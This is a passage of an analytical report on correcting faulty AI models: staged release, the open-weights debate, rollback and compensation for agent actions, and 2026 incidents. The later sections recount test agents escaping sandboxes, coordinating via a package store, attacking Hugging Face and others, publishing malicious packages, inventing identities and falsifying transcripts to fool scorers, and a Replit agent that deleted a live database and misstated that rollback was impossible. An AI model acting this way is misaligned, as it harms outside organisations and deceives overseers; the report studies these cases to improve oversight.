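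Some faults arise only after the developer has tested the model. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. A customer could cause a similar change by training an open model on badly chosen examples, and no test of the original model would reveal it.

Of the four precautions, staged release is the most useful against misalignment, because the developer does not have to know what it is looking for. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, but its users noticed it. A staged release is still unlikely to reveal misalignment in a model that behaves well for months, or a fault that few users would recognise.

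### The case for openness

The companies that defend open weights think this discussion gives central control too much credit. On 24 July 2026 many of them published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft organised it and that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Google and Meta also signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The companies were responding to talk in Washington of restricting Chinese open models after the success of Kimi K3.

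The letter argues that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. Intruders can break into closed models, people can misuse them, and they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If a few companies provide all the most advanced models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open models let a broad community study how they behave, find their weaknesses, develop safeguards and improve them.

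Good evidence shows that outsiders use this access. Casper and colleagues, who worry about open weights, say that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best. Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models as harshly as they liked because they had the weights. With a closed model, outsiders can usually study only its answers, and the company can limit that access too.

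Outsiders can also repair a model without waiting for the developer. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Many users would call this a correction, but Wallace and colleagues cite it as an example of an "uncensored" version when they explain how people remove refusals. The same freedom that lets people repair a model lets them strip its safeguards, and they will disagree about which of the two a given change is.

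Open weights also let users keep a version they trust. A company with its own copy of a model receives an update only when it chooses to install it, so an error like OpenAI's in April 2025 would not reach all users at once. The company would also have been safe from the Fable 5 shutdown, when one government order cut off every customer. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in to its own systems. A company that runs such a model itself can keep sensitive records in-house, and no supplier can withdraw the model halfway through the investigation.

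That case supports the claim that open models help defenders, but it is weaker evidence on whether openness helps people correct the models themselves. Openness helps people find faults and write fixes. It also makes it harder to get those fixes to the people who run the faulty version, because they can decline good updates as well as bad ones.

### Amodei's reply and the remaining disagreements

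Anthropic did not sign the letter, and critics accused it of using safety to protect its closed models from competition. Axios reports that they included David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House. Three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

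Amodei instead wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment before release. Amodei also supports tighter controls on sales of advanced chips to China and action against large-scale distillation. The reply mentions the modular training research as a sign that developers may find ways to make open models safer, and says that the risk of such models should be judged by testing.

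The two sides agree on more than the public argument suggested. Both reject a general ban, and both think open models increase competition, widen access and give customers more control. Both also want narrow legal and commercial rules against the misuse of distillation. Casper and colleagues accept the benefits of openness too, and say that the benefits and the dangers both arise because nobody controls the copies. They want developers to be open about their research, methods and tests as well as their weights. This would help with correction, since an outsider cannot learn from the weights alone what the developer filtered out or which faults it looked for.

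Both sides have commercial interests, so those interests don't show who is right. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Microsoft rents out machines for running models. The disagreement is about a few questions of fact.

One question is whether access to the weights leads to earlier discovery of faults. The letter assumes that it does, and Amodei doubts that it necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop. The best-known failures of closed models give the letter little support, because users noticed the problems in Bing, GPT-4o and Grok by reading the answers. Amazon's researchers also got past Fable 5's safeguards without needing its weights. Weights are likely to matter more for faults that do not show in the answers, such as hidden deception, because researchers may have to look inside the model to find them. To settle the question,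 somebody would have to compare how long similar faults stayed undiscovered in open and closed models.

The sides also disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The answer probably differs between fields. A software company can sometimes fix a weakness within days of learning about it, so a model that finds weaknesses may help the company as much as the attacker. Amodei expects defenders to fare worse in biology, because an attacker might be able to make a dangerous virus quickly from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

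If governments required developers to test their models and publish the results, some of the evidence in these disputes would become public, though the disputes would not be settled. In August 2026 the US government had a voluntary review programme for advanced models that apparently left out open-weight ones. MacCarthy thinks this is a mistake. The exemption's defenders usually argue that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, and nobody treats this as a reason to exempt them.

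The defence is weaker still for misalignment, because few users would want to strip out training that keeps a model honest. If a test found a tendency to deceive and the developer corrected it before release, users would have the correction from the start, without hearing about a fault or installing anything, and most would keep it. For this to work widely, the Chinese companies that make many of the strongest open models would have to take part. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons, since it has an interest in that too, but that cooperation would not necessarily extend to tests for misalignment.

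## Which of an agent's actions can be undone?

Rolling back a model may remove a fault, but it does not undo what an agent has already done. If an agent running on a faulty model has emailed a client the wrong price, the client still has the email after the developer restores an older model. How much people can repair depends on which actions the agent took.

### Restoring the agent without restoring the world

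*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's situation at any moment into two parts. The epistemic state consists of the agent's instructions, the results it has received and its reasoning so far. The world state is whatever the agent has changed outside itself, such as files, bookings and messages. Software can always restore an earlier epistemic state, because the harness only has to delete the text after a chosen point, but it can restore the world state only as far as the agent's actions can be undone. A model rollback changes neither state, so the older model continues from both as the newer one left them.

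Restoring only the agent's epistemic state (what it knows) can make things worse. Suppose an agent buys a plane ticket and crashes, and an operator restarts it from a point before the purchase. The agent has no record of the ticket, so it buys another. Programmers guard against this by giving each request a fixed number, which lets the airline's system recognise a repeated request and ignore it. *Agent libOS* (2026) compares several such methods and concludes that a log or restore point on the agent's own side is not enough once the agent acts on outside systems.

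Memory is also harder to restore in agents that keep notes from one task to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, found that deleting a record often leaves behind the summaries and search indexes made from it. The agent might therefore still act on a false belief after an operator deletes the record that contained it.

### Four classes of action

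Zhai and colleagues sort actions by their effect on the world state. Some actions, such as reading a file, querying a database or fetching a web page, don't change it, so there is nothing to undo.

An action is reversible if another action can return the world exactly to its previous state. For example, an agent can delete a file it has just created or turn off a setting it has just turned on.

A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a later action can bring the world to an acceptable state. A traveller can cancel a ticket for a fee, and the sender of a mistaken email can send a correction. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or if it would cost too much, as with a settled payment or the deletion of data that nobody has backed up.

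The line between compensable and irreversible actions depends on what people find acceptable. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, while Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Both are reasonable, because a correction is enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time but achieves little if it revealed another customer's medical records. The agent uses the same tool in both cases, so a fixed label on the tool will sometimes be wrong.

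A more capable model does not make a past action easier to undo. Zhai and colleagues write that a better planner "cannot unsend an email that has already been delivered". People can reduce the problem beforehand by changing the tools, for example by adding a cancel function to a booking service. Zhai and colleagues measure how forgiving a task is by the share of its tools that are reversible or have no effect. If eight of an agent's ten tools are in these classes, the ratio is 0.8. The ratio is easy to work out in advance, but it counts tools rather than uses, so it would still be 0.8 if the agent spent its whole day sending emails with one of the other two.

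### Sagas and compensating steps

Compensation is much older than language models. A database normally groups related changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. If a bank transfer fails after the money has left one account, the database puts the money back. To guarantee this, it often has to lock the records involved until the transaction ends. Locking them for a few milliseconds is fine, but a process that takes hours would hold up everyone else who needs them.

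In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a solution in a paper called *Sagas*. A saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones, each paired with a compensating transaction that can offset it, as Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, explain. Call the steps T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₄, and their compensations C₁ to C₄. If T₄ fails without taking effect, the system runs

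T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁.

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If an agent opens an account for a customer and then places an order from it, it has to cancel the order before it closes the account. Recent designs for agents keep this rule, including *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026).

One drawback of this flexibility is that each small transaction takes effect immediately, so other people can see the result of T₁ and act on it while T₃ is still running. A compensation can also fail, for instance because the airline's cancellation service is down.

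Sagas are harder to use with agents. The programmer of an ordinary booking system knows the steps in advance and can write a compensation for each, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, and Perera and colleagues point out that no developer can anticipate every path it might take.

### Undoing one task, step by step

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to arrange a visit to a client. The agent searches for flights, enters one in a shared planning file, buys the $400 ticket with the company card, and emails the client to confirm 14 May. An hour later the manager notices that the visit should be on 21 May. The agent then tries to undo its actions, starting with the most recent.

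| Step, latest first | Class | How to undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the client | Compensable | Send a correction | The client has read the first message and may have acted on it |
| Charge to the card | Compensable | Cancel the ticket and ask for a refund | A cancellation fee of, say, $60 |
| Edit to the shared file | Reversible | Restore the previous version | Nothing, if nobody has used or changed the file |
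| Flight search | No effect | Nothing to do | Nothing |

Undoing the actions in reverse order suits this case because the client stops relying on the wrong date before the agent does anything else. The whole undo costs $60 and is slightly embarrassing. It would be more disruptive if the client had already moved another meeting to make room, which the agent would only know if the client mentioned it.

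The agent's edit to the shared file is reversible at first, but its consequences can become permanent once someone acts on it. Suppose a colleague saw the new entry after ten minutes, booked a non-refundable meeting room for 14 May, and added the room number to the file. Restoring the old version would now delete the colleague's note along with the agent's mistake, and the company would still have to pay for the room.

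Researchers have begun to design systems that help prevent a rollback from doing new damage. *DART* (2026) describes one that checks whether later work depends on a step before it allows a rollback. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) treats a related case, in which several agents write to the same place and undoing one agent's work must not undo another's. Neither approach can recover money that an agent has already spent on, for example, a room.

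Speed matters more for agents than for chatbots. OpenAI needed about five days to notice and reverse the flattery in GPT-4o. If a faulty agent had been editing a busy company's files for five days, people would have built on many of those edits before anyone tried to restore the files.

### Undo systems and their test results

Undo works best when one operator controls everything the agent can change. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that repairs faults in cloud services, meaning websites and applications that run across many machines in data centres. Its four agents respectively detect faults, diagnose them, repair them and undo failed repairs. Only the repair and undo agents may change anything, and they never work at the same time.

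Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the service and gives it a severity score:

μ = *w*₁ × (active alerts) + *w*₂ × (broken service guarantees) + *w*₃ × (unhealthy machines),

where the multipliers *w* set how much each kind of trouble counts. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If μ is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent goes back through the commands, latest first, and restores the recorded state of each component. In one illustration, a repair installs a faulty version of a program and the score climbs from 15 to 30. The undo brings it back to 15, and the repair agent can try something else.

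Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o. It solved nine when it could undo failed attempts before retrying, three when it retried without undoing them, and two when it had only one attempt. A failed repair usually left the service in a worse state, so retrying from there rarely worked. The version with undo took about 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 for a single attempt. STRATUS also solved half of another set of 18 problems. In eight problems, however, it relied on restarting components, which cleared the artificial faults in the test but might not clear real ones.

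STRATUS is designed never to leave a service worse than it found it, but this guarantee assumes that an undo restores the earlier state exactly. That is realistic for settings that the cloud platform records, but Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems. A command that corrupted customers' data without setting off an alert would also count as harmless under the severity score.

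An office agent's actions are harder to undo because it works in programs that belong to many companies. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe TaskVM, a system they built for agents that operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing. It tracks what the user wants to change, what must stay the same and what the screen shows. A separate checker examines new screenshots instead of relying on the agent's report. TaskVM also marks each step as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and before a rollback it shows the user which steps it can restore.

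TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 for an ordinary agent using the same model, and took about 2.2 times as long. It restored an earlier state in four of the six trials that required it. Two ordinary agents failed all eight of their trials because neither had a restore command. The samples are small, and one fault in TaskVM's rollback was still unrepaired when Yang and colleagues published. The agent and the checker both ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could make the same errors. That would be a serious weakness if the model itself were at fault.

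In a user study, 37 people supervised an agent, once through TaskVM and once through a chat window. The agent's behaviour was recorded in advance and was identical in both cases. People rated their ability to recover from errors at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat window, and 11 used rollback with TaskVM, compared with two in the chat window. But when the researchers scored people's interventions, 12 out of 35 succeeded with each interface. The study is good evidence that people want an undo button and feel safer with one, though it does not show that the button helped them get better results.

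Perera and colleagues apply sagas to agents more directly. Their software sits between the agent and its tools and logs every action. If an action fails, the software retries it, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, it works back through the log and compensates for each step. This requires information about which tool offsets which, such as *cancelFlight* for *bookFlight*, and where to find details like the confirmation number. Tool makers can supply this information; otherwise, the software queries a language model for it.

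In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The researchers made the third booking fail, so the agent had to cancel the other two. Agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash failed all three runs without the software and succeeded in two of three with it. Agents using GPT-5.4, a stronger model, failed every run with or without the software. Three runs are weak evidence, but cancelling two flights is about as simple as a compensation can be.

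More worryingly, the software assumes that any tool with no known compensation has no side effects. This assumption keeps it from raising an error whenever an agent does something harmless, such as printing a line of text. But it also means the software would treat an irreversible bank transfer as harmless, and might report a complete rollback even though the money was gone.

Undoing too much is also a problem. Perera and colleagues removed the usual limits from an older system, SagaLLM, and gave it a task that could not succeed. It kept making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. In a simulation this only wastes computing time, but a real agent might have sent thousands of cancellation messages. Zhai and colleagues tried to reduce this waste by going back only to the first step that conflicts with the user's new wishes. In simulated tasks, this threw away an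 average of 0.8 completed steps, compared with 11.4 for undoing everything and starting again, and the results were about equally good.

Most agent systems have no form of rollback. Ding and colleagues examined 435 works on agents that keep memory or other records between tasks, and found rollback, which they call "the rarest capability", in only 27, or about 6%. In the same collection, 200 works dealt with writing new information and 269 with retrieving it. The 27 include systems that can only correct their own memory, and Ding and colleagues think that undoing effects on the outside world is rarer still. Their collection is not a full count of the field and covers research more than commercial products, but the gap between rollback and the other capabilities is large.

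If a developer discovered that a model had been faulty for a month, it would also have to find out what agents using the model had done. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to tell which requests from its business customers belong to the same agent run. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes giving every task an identifier that passes to each system the task touches, so that software could later find and reverse all the task's changes. *Agent libOS* treats each compensation (an action that offsets an earlier one) as a new action that needs its own authorisation, so a company that responds to an incident by cutting off all of an agent's access may also remove the permissions needed to repair the damage.

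### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual requests through which an agent uses a tool, from its business customers' traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified each call, and by this rough measure only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

That is a small share, but agents take many steps. If each action independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 200 actions has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.992²⁰⁰) of containing at least one irreversible action, and the average run would contain 1.6. The chance passes 50% at 87 actions.

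Real actions are unlikely to be independent. An agent that answers customers sends many emails, while an agent that edits code may send none. Suppose 8% of actions are irreversible in one run out of ten, and none are in the other nine. The overall share is still 0.8%, but only about 10% of runs include an irreversible action, and those runs include about 16 each. The true share of runs with an irreversible action could also be higher than 80%. If every agent finished its task by sending one or two emails, every run would include one. Anthropic analysed each call separately and could not reconstruct whole runs, so the true share cannot be calculated from its data.

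The 0.8% figure has other weaknesses. Claude made the classifications, and privacy reasons kept Anthropic from checking the underlying data by hand. Some of the calls probably came from tests with no real effects. Nearly half involved software engineering, where programmers routinely keep every earlier version of their files. Anthropic expects agents to spread into fields with higher stakes.

Most irreversible actions are not mistakes. Most emails to customers, for example, are emails somebody wanted to send. If, for illustration, one in 100 irreversible actions were wrong, a 200-action run would contain an average of 0.016 irreversible mistakes, or about one every 60 runs. A company with 6,000 such runs a day would then have about 100 irreversible mistakes a day.

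### Approval, delay and narrow permissions

When nobody can undo an action, people have to prevent the harm, most obviously by making the agent ask a person first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists referring a decision to a person as one of six ways for software to interrupt an agent, along with pausing it and narrowing its permissions. Going by Anthropic's figures, an agent that had to ask only before irreversible actions would probably ask once or twice in an average run of 200 actions, compared with 200 times if it had to ask before every action.

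In practice, many users soon stop approving every action an agent takes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the setting. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who have used it 750 times do so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the product, but its users' behaviour supports it. Interrupting works well for code edits, which a programmer can reverse, but it can't undo an email that has already been sent.

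Approval also depends on the person understanding the request. Yang and colleagues questioned people who were supervising an agent through the chat window. The participants were about 71% confident on average, but they answered every question correctly in only nine of 20 cases. An agent may describe its action misleadingly, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's tests. A safer approval screen would show the actual recipient, text and amount, taken from the harness rather than the agent's summary.

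Software can do some of this checking. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. A person first lists what reverses each tool's effects and how much is lost in the reversal. An exact inverse can score up to 1, a step that only compensates for the effects scores less, and an irreversible action scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the gate blocks any that score below 0.80.

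Kang and colleagues tried the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task-completion scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Qwen3-8B, a small model, improved from 0.35 to 0.46 on the airline tasks, perhaps because the gate stopped some of its mistakes. But gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the shop tasks. The gate can block a hard-to-reverse order even when the customer has asked for it, and a stronger agent is more likely to have been right. Kang and colleagues did not measure how much harm the gate prevented.

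A delay is less disruptive than a block. Some email programs hold each message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it, and an agent's outbox could hold messages for an hour. Zhai and colleagues suggest arranging work so that irreversible steps come last. In the client visit example, the agent would prepare the file, the booking and the email, and the manager would look at all three before the agent paid for anything. Delay also leaves other people less time to act on a mistake before someone finds it. But the fare may rise during the delay, and some tasks, such as blocking a stolen card, cannot wait. A delay helps only if somebody uses it to check the work, and an hour would be far too short for a fault that takes days to notice.

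Narrow permissions work even if nobody notices a problem. In STRATUS, the agents that detect and diagnose faults can read information but cannot change it. The repair agent cannot permanently delete a file, because its tools move the file to a backup instead. This uses some storage but lets the deletion be undone. Tallam also proposes that an agent should never have more authority than the person or agent that gave it the task, and that permissions should be able to change during a task. For example, an agent that has read a confidential document could lose the right to send messages outside the company.

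Restricting what an agent can do leaves more work for people. If the travel agent may draft emails but not send them, the manager has to send every one, including the many that were fine. Spending limits create less extra work. A card with a $500 limit would have let the agent buy the $400 ticket without asking, and would cap the loss at $500 even if the agent tried to buy the same ticket 50 times overnight.

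## What did it take to clean up after agents that acted outside their task?

Narrow permissions limit the damage only while the agent stays inside them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents had gone beyond their tasks during security tests and targeted real organisations. All three had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so these cases don't show how often a customer's agent would do the same. They are better evidence of how long people take to notice such an agent and who has to repair the damage.

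### OpenAI and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that require a model to find and exploit a software weakness. In July 2026 OpenAI used it to test GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that the company had trained to be unusually persistent. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and fetched the software it needed from an internal package store. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

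OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the first warning signs to training runs in May. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, so the store became a message board, which OpenAI had not intended. By 26 May agents had found a way through the store to the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

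On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The on-call staff traced it to the run, found that agents were using the store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents carried on until 4 July, when their activity crashed the store, and OpenAI discovered only then that they had taken it over. It rebuilt the store, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online. OpenAI had not repaired the models, and the research model had gone through part of its training while the earlier message board was active.

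METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents went on to use a new message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

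Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server programs that process datasets for Hugging Face. They went from controlling one such program to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They took credentials for cloud accounts, the company's private network and its staff messaging system. They also downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data, moving some of it through public pages on the site. They changed the code in one private repository and proposed adding it to the main version, but the change never reached a live product.

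The agents destroyed very little. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Every destructive command it sent to the cloud service was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort real alerts from false ones, flagged the break-in. The company went to the police, then announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). At that point it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

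On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual requests on its own systems, which agents were attacking. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own clean-up. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. The two companies compared their findings and concluded that they were probably investigating the same attack, which had begun nine days earlier.

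By then the attack on Hugging Face was over, and OpenAI had not stopped it. METR found that activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. Hugging Face closed the way in and removed the remaining access.

OpenAI staff began shutting down the runs about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine underlying the package store and created a new administrator account. Some of these agents ran on a different research model and got in using material that earlier agents had left in the store and the clean-up had missed.

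OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down and had locked away their weights. On 29 July it found one more version still in use and shut it down. It took OpenAI ten days from the alert to account for all the models, even though every copy was on machines it controlled.

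Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials, hired outside investigators, and advised its users to change their access tokens and check their accounts for strange activity. It had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the agents had done. Commercial models blocked this work because the records contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

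The agents had also exploited previously unknown weaknesses in the package store's software, which other companies use too. JFrog, which makes the software, had to write fixes, and Willison notes that the new version's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face were compromised.

Stolen credentials stop working once their owner replaces them, but nobody can make copied code secret again. Hugging Face has to rely on OpenAI to delete what the agents took, and it has to hope that nobody else found the data the agents moved through public pages.

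Investigators also had to be careful with the agents' own records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, usually to deceive the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors use. METR did not check this claim or the rest of OpenAI's account of its response, which fell outside its investigation.

### Anthropic's incidents

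On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and two days later Anthropic began to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three such cases. In each, Claude had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran it.

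In the most serious incident, which spanned four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer data. In at least one run it also downloaded every user's email address, deleted a user's account and changed other records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

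An unreleased research model lost contact with its practice machine and scanned about 9,000 addresses for another target. It broke into an outside company's systems, downloaded files and installed a program for controlling a machine remotely.

PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package after about an hour. Otherwise, the incidents came to light only when Anthropic's review found all three on 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. Anthropic began telling the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the incidents.

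The review had also missed a set of test runs, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. One of them, from January, showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 using a password it had found to take over another organisation's machine. The model changed the machine's settings to make it easier to enter, and it read one person's private information. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this search found no further cases.

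No person stopped any of these agents. Mythos 5 ran out of time while preparing another malicious package, and Opus 4.7 stopped when the company's system no longer responded. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the harness kept it running until it had used up its text allowance. Only the research model stopped by choice, after it recognised the name of a real company.

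That decision may have been lucky. When Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If every ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have carried on much longer.

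The affected companies had to change passwords, look for programs the agents had left behind and check their records. The long delay makes such repairs harder. A company can usually restore a deleted account from a backup, but by the time it notices the account is missing, the right backup may no longer exist. Restoring the whole database to its state in April would erase everything its customers have done since. Restoring a backup also would not make the email addresses private again.

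### The revised diagnosis

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to misalignment. By this account, Claude was wrong about its surroundings but otherwise did what the exercise asked. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote while working.

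The new diagnosis rests mainly on experiments with the Mythos 5 run. Researchers showed the model's tool results, one at a time, to fresh copies of it, which classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly interpreted its evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the real internet, but once it had committed to a plan, it explained the signs away.

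The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When they made it more obvious that the internet was real, the model mentioned this possibility more often but continued at about the same rate. It gave up its original route only when they inserted a line stating outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of the replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. A reminder of which targets were allowed stopped the model 90% of the time if it came right before the next action, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three turns in between.

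Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Unlike Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company and assumed it had permission. It mostly stopped when the researchers added a notice forbidding access.

The fix depends on the diagnosis. Closing the internet connection would be enough if a wrong setting was the only cause, but if the model's own tendencies also contributed, they could appear wherever it runs, including in Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic looked for a single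 cause in the training and did not find one.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's tests were more open from the start, because it deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and developers' filters against hacking were off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not entirely independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

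In the worst case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files and messages to other people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code.

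AISI noticed the agent's activity on the morning of 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began investigating within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models. The response was fast but came three days after the first action. The alert depended on the agent using Tor, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

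People outside AISI had already limited the damage. The maintainer refused the malicious change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. GitHub helped AISI remove what the agent had left on the site and notify the users it had contacted. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warned that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because somebody was careful.

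GitHub could delete a fake account, but the maintainer could not get back the time spent on it, and open-source maintainers are often volunteers. People who have dealt with an invented colleague may also be slower to trust strangers who offer help. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to complete within its limits, but the agent also misbehaved in runs without that mistake.

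### A false police tip and two deletions

An agent can cause this sort of trouble without breaking into anything. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so there was little to repair. Anthropic reported it on 9 October along with other unintended actions on real websites, called the overall impact minimal, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If detectives had believed the tip, a retraction two months later would have come too late to save them the work of investigating it.

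Agents have also done damage in ordinary use, with the normal product safeguards on. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the application's live database of records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin soon noticed and asked whether the data could be restored. The agent said a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to keep test databases separate from live ones, so that an agent building an application could not reach the live data.

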